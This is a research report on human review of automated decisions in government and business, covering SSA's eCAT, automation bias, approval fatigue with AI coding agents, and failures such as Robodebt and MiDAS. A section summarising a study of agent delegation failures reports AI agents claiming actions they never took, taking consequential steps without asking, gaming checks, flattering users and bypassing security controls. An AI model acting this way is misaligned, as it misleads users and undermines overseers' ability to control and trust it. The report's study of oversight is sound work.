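The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025) already requires disability examiners to consider all the evidence in the record and to follow five steps in a fixed order. They ask whether the claimant is doing substantial work, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches a listed condition, whether the claimant can still do a past job, and whether the claimant can do any other job. They stop as soon as one step settles the claim.

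eCAT turns these steps into screens and required fields, and an examiner's entries determine which questions come next. If she enters that the claimant is working, she gets a series of questions about work, as the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) describes. The program then generates a Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes a key part of the record that judges review.

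Talbert, a data scientist, argues that this gives the software's design some of the force of law. If eCAT makes a lawful line of reasoning hard to use, that reasoning will not appear in the explanation, and a court will have no reason to ask why it is missing. He cites a software change that stopped examiners from inadvertently using one of the rules that link a claimant's work capacity, age, education and experience to an outcome. The SSA did not change the regulation itself.

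That example is weaker than the general argument because the agency may have blocked only mistakes. Examiners can also write in their own words. In *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026), the Social Security Administration tells them to discuss relevant evidence that no other section covers, and bans stock phrases in the evaluation of symptoms. An examiner who had read the physiotherapist's note could therefore include it.

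The Inspector General found a different problem in a state agency where three of the four offices had not received the SSA's training. Most examiners in those offices decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards, so the explanation did not always contain the whole rationale. A judge could have read an orderly five-step analysis that did not reflect how the examiner had reached the decision.

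Some evidence suggests that the tool affected outcomes. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) sampled 500 claims that examiners had decided without a doctor's sign-off. Examiners allowed 39.1 per cent of claims with eCAT and 50.0 per cent without it. Inspectors found 11 instances where the examiner had not addressed a relevant policy issue, such as the claimant's credibility, all in cases decided without eCAT. The two groups had similar characteristics, but claims were not randomly assigned to them. The inspectors also did not assess whether any decision was correct, so the tool may have prevented unjustified awards or caused unjustified refusals.

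In a separate sample of 500 appeals, judges allowed 73.4 per cent of claims that examiners had processed with eCAT and 65.1 per cent of the others. This gap could arise if eCAT caused more wrong refusals, but also if its better-organised explanations helped judges recognise good claims. Of the 52 judges and legal advisers who answered a survey, 36 found the documentation sufficient for following the reasoning, but they could have followed it just as easily if it had left something out.

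The Social Security Administration (SSA) may be replacing eCAT. Its *Required Written Analysis for a Failure to Follow Prescribed Treatment Determination* (2024) names both eCAT and a newer case-processing system, while the 2026 instruction mentions only the newer one. Examiners still have to produce the same explanation. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes an SSA AI tool, IMAGEN, that analyses medical records to help examiners find relevant passages. Unlike eCAT, which structures how an examiner reasons about the evidence, IMAGEN can affect which evidence she reads.

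### Niu's argument and remedies

Niu's "Chancellor Trap" is the gradual transfer of control from decision-makers to whoever prepares their papers. Approving a polished draft takes far less effort than checking it against the record, so decision-makers have good reason to depend on the draft. This matches Aghion and Tirole's result. Niu adds that an efficient administration may absorb its errors internally, so they never become public and nobody corrects their cause.

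To test this, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a database of AI failures compiled largely from news reports. When a country's score on a United Nations index of online public services rose by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that the database recorded any failure there the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. This estimate just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method gave a statistically significant estimate, but it covered only six of the countries.

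Niu acknowledges that countries with better digital services may simply have fewer failures. The index measures services such as online forms, not whether AI prepares officials' decisions. The data therefore provide little evidence about the trap, and the case for it rests mainly on the history and on the economics of checking.

The most relevant of Niu's four remedies is a log of what the system left out. It would list documents the system found but ranked too low and passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. Auditors could then see, for instance, that physiotherapists' notes regularly failed to reach the model. But if the model received page 212 and didn't mention it in the summary, the log would record that page as included. To catch such an omission, an auditor would have to compare the summary with the file.

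Niu would also make officials pause before important decisions to request more evidence, check where it came from or write down why they approve. An agency head who chose to write reasons could base them entirely on the one-page summary, so the pause helps only if it sends her back to the source record, which a later section covers. Niu also proposes pairing each recommendation with a mandatory counter-argument. The counter-argument could recover the note only if its author worked from the whole file. Finally, Niu proposes a safety team that is independent of the system's developers and can block its release. The team could refuse to approve a summariser until someone had measured how often it dropped decisive facts.

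### Whether the machine is the better filter

Human aides have always filtered files for officials, and officials have always missed things in them. In some of the appeals the Inspector General sampled, the written decision said the file contained no opinion from the agency's medical consultant, although there was one in the eCAT explanation. At two minutes a page, a 400-page file takes more than 13 hours to read. More than 2.1 million people sought help from the Social Security Administration's disability programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026), so not many files can get that much attention.

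An official with half an hour could read 15 of the 400 pages. If she chose them at random, she would have less than a 4 per cent chance of reading page 212. Experienced officials know where to look and would do better. But a program can process all 400, and even if it omitted one decisive fact in five, it would report the rest.

A principal can therefore lose real authority and get better decisions. In the earlier example, suppose she is informed 10 per cent of the time when she works with the slow aide. Her expected payoff, before subtracting her effort, is about 59 out of 100. With the thorough software, she could investigate less, be informed only 2 per cent of the time, and still get about 86. But if α were 0.5 instead of 0.9, she would get about 49. It could take her a long time to find this out, because she decides so few cases independently.

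Human aides also have advantages that this calculation does not include. Ministers can ask an aide what he left out, and may hear about it anyway from a colleague who read different papers. An aide's oversights affect only the files he handles.

An agency could test whether the proxy's wider reading helps officials more than its omissions harm them. Experienced officials would first read every page of several hundred closed files to establish the right decisions. The agency would then randomly assign other officials to decide the same cases from the full file in the usual time, from a colleague's summary, or from the proxy's summary. If those who used the proxy's summaries made the fewest errors, the benefit would outweigh the harm, at least for that kind of claim. As in any test of fidelity, files that depend on a single fact would need separate results.

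That experiment would measure accuracy but not who controls the outcome. To measure control, the agency could write two accurate summaries of each file, one emphasising the 200-metre walk and the other the two days in bed, and give each official one at random. Because officials disagree even about the same file, the agency would have to compare the two groups' overall refusal rates. If 60 per cent refused after reading about the walk and 30 per cent after reading about the days in bed, the choice of summary would determine the result in at least 30 of every 100 decisions.

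## Why human reviewers miss a proxy's errors

The agency could show its reviewers the whole file instead of a summary, and highlight the physiotherapist's note about the two days in bed next to the proxy's recommendation to refuse. A reviewer could then catch the error, but she may still confirm the refusal. Several of the reasons for this become stronger as the proxy improves, because a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake gets little practice at finding one and has little reason to look.

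### Too little time

The clerk who had nine seconds for each refusal could read about 40 words in that time. She could read the physiotherapist's note, but not also check the rules on claimants who cannot repeat a walk.

The best-known case of rushed review involves PxDx, a system at the large US health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in March 2023. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and sent any mismatch to a company doctor to reject. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they could submit 50 rejections at a time without opening a file.

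Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine tests, that the software matched codes and used no AI, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients could still be left with the bill, and Cigna's reply does not show that a doctor assessed each claim before rejecting it. If the reported figures are right, doctors signed off on the software's denials without reviewing them.

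More time does not guarantee a better review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, faults that cause no visible failure. Participants missed some even after running tests and inspecting outputs, because they had not produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects or, sometimes, had misread the evidence they had. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether her check worked. The participants were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

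### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, and the radiologists could check each one against the scan. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45 per cent when it was wrong.

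Experiments closer to public administration have had more mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. A second study of 904 people had the same result, but these participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern *selective adherence*.

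A third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It was done shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm with discriminatory results, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert. The evidence for selective adherence in this work therefore comes from the public, not from officials. The test for automation bias compares deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so someone who defers to every confident adviser would show no automation bias but would still confirm a proxy's mistakes.

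In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop a biased system. Working with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

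One group of professionals chose without AI. A second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two models equally often. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with the generic model favoured men despite the warning.

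University of Washington researchers found a stronger effect in a hiring experiment with 528 people, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. Names and affiliations indicated race. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The equal credentials may have enlarged the effect, since participants had no strong reason to prefer anyone else.

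Explaining a system to its users may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

It is also hard to prove that a machine has biased a particular official. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires knowing the correct, unbiased outcome. In hiring, for example, the company that built the system and the employer that uses it may disagree about which outcome is fair.

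### Anchoring on the first answer

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, even when it is irrelevant, an effect called *anchoring*. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 when it had stopped at 65. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

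Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who disagrees with the proxy. Suppose a caseworker would have awarded a claimant $100 a week if she had started from a blank form. The proxy proposes $60, which she thinks is too low, so she raises it to $80. The agency would count this as an override and therefore as evidence of independent review, but the claimant still loses $20 a week.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's grades influenced choices even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' age, income and other characteristics, which participants could also see. This could be anchoring, or participants may have sensibly given the advice some weight. To tell which, researchers would have to compare people who saw the grade first with people who saw it only after choosing.

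### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about the operators of industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. That includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when the hardest problems arise. People also cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

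Bainbridge also warned that early results from an automated plant could be misleading, because its first operators had learned to run it by hand. A benefits agency's trial of a proxy could be misleading for the same reason. Its current caseworkers know what "on a good day" implies because they have read thousands of letters. Recruits who have only ever confirmed a proxy's decisions would lack that experience, so the quality of review could fall years after a successful trial.

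Some medical evidence fits this account. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors found growths unaided, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes, though noticing those mistakes seems to require the same skill.

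Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same decline affects people who supervise AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time but give developers less practice at reading code. Experts also rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when a programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

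### Fatigue from approval requests

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before taking a risky step. After enough of these requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so the same people can be critical when they have a whole proposal to consider.

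When dangerous commands are rare, users who catch every one approve nearly as many requests as users who catch none, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Assessing users' care therefore requires their detection rate, which Anthropic measured with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The share who refused was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

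Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous command, so testers who got through 50 prompts may just have clicked faster. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight also use artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real workplaces are only beginning.

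In Anthropic's earlier, less favourable test, the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company said the check could not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. Human reviewers' low detection rate is a reason to doubt routine clicking, but it does not show that careful review fails.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not contain enough information for an informed choice. For example, a user may approve a short command that runs a script without seeing what the script does. Similarly, an agency head who is asked to approve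 "batch 17" may do so without seeing the decisions in it.

### The cost of disagreeing

Even an alert and skilled reviewer may have good reasons to agree with the proxy. If reading a file carefully takes 20 minutes and the proxy is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, she would spend about 17 hours reading for each error she found. If her manager counts the files she closes, those hours count against her. Confirming a decision takes one click, while overriding it usually requires written reasons. She can also blame the system if she confirms a wrong refusal, but not if she overrides a correct one.

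Some employers explicitly press staff to follow a tool's output. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage. But managers who enforce such a target penalise staff for using their own judgement, even if the tool is officially only a guide.

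Reviewers may also side with their employer even when no one threatens them. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing the company and put its interests before their own view of fairness. The participants also complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without such feedback, reviewers get no credit for correctly overriding the proxy and have no reason to stop confirming its mistakes.

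### The failures that people notice

These causes would do less harm if the worst errors were also the easiest to see. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found signs of the opposite. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from the discussion site Reddit and looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that its user did not expect or want. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups:

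| Group | Example | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Takes a consequential step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flatters the user or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
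| Exposure of information | Reveals data to someone who should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

These shares describe what people complain about online, mostly in programming forums. To study individual experience, the researchers showed 73 regular users of AI agents short scenarios, each illustrating one category of failure. Participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious categories as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures. They also rated taking consequential steps without asking, and reporting work that had not been done, as both serious and hard to notice.

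Participants rated imagined events, so the correlation shows what they expected, not what they would have caught. They may also have rated some failures as serious because nobody would see them. Any survey of this kind will undercount hidden failures, because people can report only the failures they noticed.

People also often fail to recall delegation failures they have experienced. Before seeing the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific delegation failure. None mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 who later saw that scenario said they had experienced it. An agency that asked its reviewers what the proxy gets wrong would probably hear about a few obvious annoyances, and might conclude that the proxy had no serious problems.

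### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also make the mistake of deferring too little. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals they studied suffered from *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and not from automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more with its help than without it.

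The advice may have been unusually good, because the models had learned from the same pool of applicants that the professionals were judging. A participant who always followed the generic model would have earned more, but she would also have favoured men, so an employer might reasonably want her to ignore it.

People seem most likely to reject good advice after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake or when they consider themselves experts. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre were also least willing to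 rely on AI for "soft" qualities that they thought they could judge better in person.

Rejecting good advice can do more damage than missing bad advice, because a reasonably accurate proxy gives far more of the former. Suppose it decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who recognises half of the errors corrects 10 decisions. If she also overturns 3 per cent of the 980 correct ones, she adds about 29 new errors, and the total nearly doubles to 39. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if

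d e > f (1 − e)

where e is the proxy's error rate, d is the reviewer's detection rate and f is the share of correct decisions that she overturns. With these numbers, f has to stay below about 1 per cent. An agency that simply urged its reviewers to be more sceptical could easily make its decisions worse.

### Whether a duty to review makes things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. It also argues that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system fails, the blame tends to fall on the front-line official instead of the people who chose or built it. Green would require agencies to show in advance that a system is appropriate and that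 the planned oversight works. Walter (2023) similarly argues that governments should use human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

Evidence from child protection counts against the broadest version of Green's first claim. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, compared with 9 per cent when staff made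 the decisions. Staff were clearly not accepting the scores automatically, although the smaller gap does not by itself prove that their decisions were more accurate.

An analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) may help reconcile these results with the failures. They found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds for officials, human review will help least with the most accurate proxies, which agencies will most want to use.

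None of this disproves Green's second claim, which is hard to test because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it had not been able to promise a human reviewer. The Department of Homeland Security has used human involvement to exempt its tools from the "high-impact" safeguards, which is consistent with the claim. Requiring review can improve some decisions and still give an agency an excuse not to examine the system itself.

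The hotline staff also knew what the caller had said, which the algorithm did not take into account, so they could recognise a score that made no sense. Many reviewers lack this kind of extra information. An agency that cites Allegheny County in defence of its own reviewers should be able to name the information they have that the proxy leaves out.

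## Public programmes in which automated decisions went unchecked

Most of the evidence about reviewers comes from experiments and surveys. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have also documented public programmes in which software determined people's benefits, sometimes for years, with little effective review. None of the programmes below used a language model, and most of the software applied fixed rules.

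### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a program to decide whether people who had received welfare benefits owed some of the money back. The program spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman received benefits from July to December and correctly reported that she earned nothing. She found a job in January and earned A$26,000 by the end of the tax year in June. Averaging spreads this income over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An expert witness to the later royal commission pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes steady earnings, which students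 and people with irregular hours seldom have.

The power to recover such debts belonged to a departmental secretary. A deeming clause could make the program's decision legally the secretary's, but average earnings were still not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

In principle, people could correct a mistake by entering their real earnings online, or challenge it through an internal review and then a tribunal. But the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so many had to find old payslips, and the program used an average of their earnings if they did not reply. Officers had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week.

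The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives A$1.73 billion and more than 400,000 people. These higher figures count all debts the department raised, whether or not people paid them. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

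Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions went against averaging. The department did not appeal those decisions, which were not binding in other cases and were not available to the public.

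Recipients, legal aid lawyers and campaigners pressed the Australian government until November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Victoria Legal Aid and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, later wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the Robodebt scheme's lack of legal foundation. In a passage reproduced by the foreign ministry, DFAT, she also listed the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people she had referred.

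### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked their entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score. The tax authority still decided whether to stop or reclaim a benefit, and the state secretary for finance answered to parliament for those decisions.

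An official examined the highest-scoring applications, and parents could object and then appeal to a court. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official did not learn why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

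The recovery rules caused most of the financial damage. If a family received €10,000 for a year and could not prove that it had paid €500 of its own share, the tax authority reclaimed the full €10,000. It also refused instalment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

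Many of the parents came to the tax authority's attention through a separate anti-fraud team, not the model. The team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families. The same year an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the tax authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her managers did not follow her advice.

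A parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had been contesting these cases for years by then. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, eventually exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000. Nobody has established how many of them the risk model selected.

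### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and, where they differed, could, on the agency's behalf, find a claimant guilty of fraud. The state had reasons to want such a system, as unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

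Claimants received a questionnaire and could appeal a finding. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. In some cases it also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt but over a shorter period. Someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked the entire quarter. State law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, and the agency collected by seizing wages and tax refunds.

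Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the agency had re-examined some of the fraud findings and judged 93 per cent of those wrong. Robert Charette described the completed re-review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. It found errors in 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 accusations were wrong.

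Staff involvement may not explain the halved error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Staff may have seen more of the claimants who had answered the questionnaire, whose files contained more to go on. The 44 per cent is more informative by itself, because it shows that thousands of wrong accusations went out after an employee had been involved. Some claimants wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

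Another widely quoted error rate, 92 per cent, is less reliable because it is based on appeals, and people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives this rate because only 8 per cent of appeals confirmed fraud. The article also reports a more troubling finding by the state auditor that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

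Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. Workers' lawyers had already sued, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year, after about 22 months. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a compensation settlement.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people on low incomes to dress, wash and eat. Until 2016, the nurses who worked with each person used their own judgement to set that person's weekly hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups and gave everyone in a group the same fixed number of hours.

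Legally, the department still made the award. A nurse still visited and recorded the person's condition but could no longer adjust the hours. Anyone who disagreed could ask for a hearing. Seven people who sued in 2017 said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The programme served about 8,800 people, many of whom lost hours.

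Some of the cuts came from programming errors. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software's vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes-related problems. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly lowered the hours of people with the condition. The errors emerged during the litigation, when people who understood the formula finally examined how the state was using it.

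Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the people who lost hours, exposed the problem fairly quickly. In November 2016 a federal judge ruled that the department had not given adequate notice of how it now determined hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016). In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule for it, and had to repeat the order a week later (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018).

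The department could not simply go back to letting nurses set the hours. In an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, the federal agency that shared the cost told it that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". The agency objected that professional discretion is subjective. That is a fair concern, since two nurses may give the same person different hours, but removing discretion also took the decision away from the people best placed to notice a missing diagnosis.

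### Australia's aged-care assessments

In November 2025 Australia began using an algorithm to set funding for older people who need help at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A second algorithm determines how urgently the person needs the money.

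Legally, this is almost the reverse of a deeming clause. Emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explain that a human "assessment delegate" makes the decision but has to follow methods prescribed by the rules. In practice, those rules require the delegate to adopt the algorithm's result, and the law gives her no power to substitute another, even if she sees that it is wrong.

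The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government decided to remove the power to override the tool before the 2024–25 budget. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, objected that the group had intended something different. The department replies that funds are limited and that a standard method shares them consistently.

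People can still ask for a review, and about 800 had done so when Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* described the system. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of the decided cases. People who ask for a review are not typical, so the figure cannot be used as an error rate for everyone assessed.

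The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office Holmes had criticised over Robodebt, published an investigation on 26 October 2026. It found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and one on auditing them. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right or how often they were wrong. The investigation therefore does not prove that the algorithm usually underfunds people.

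The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. If an unqualified assessor recorded the wrong answers, the algorithm would give the wrong level even if it had no faults itself.

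The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace a clinically inappropriate result. The department only "noted" this and referred to a narrower process for complex cases. It had also begun letting assessors reopen and amend finished assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that sector experts called this a workaround. An assessor who disagreed with a funding level could be tempted to adjust the answers until the level changed. The older person might then get the right support, but the algorithm would look correct in the record, and nobody could use the case to correct it.

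The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. The opposition introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore human override. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. In November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Assessors still had no general power to override when the committee reported.

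| Programme | What the software settled | People affected | Time in use | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Whether someone owed a debt | 381,000 who paid | Over 4 years | Recipients, legal aid lawyers, tribunal members |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Which applications officials checked | Over 40,000 parents, many not selected by the model | At least 6 years | A parents' lawyer, journalists, members of parliament |
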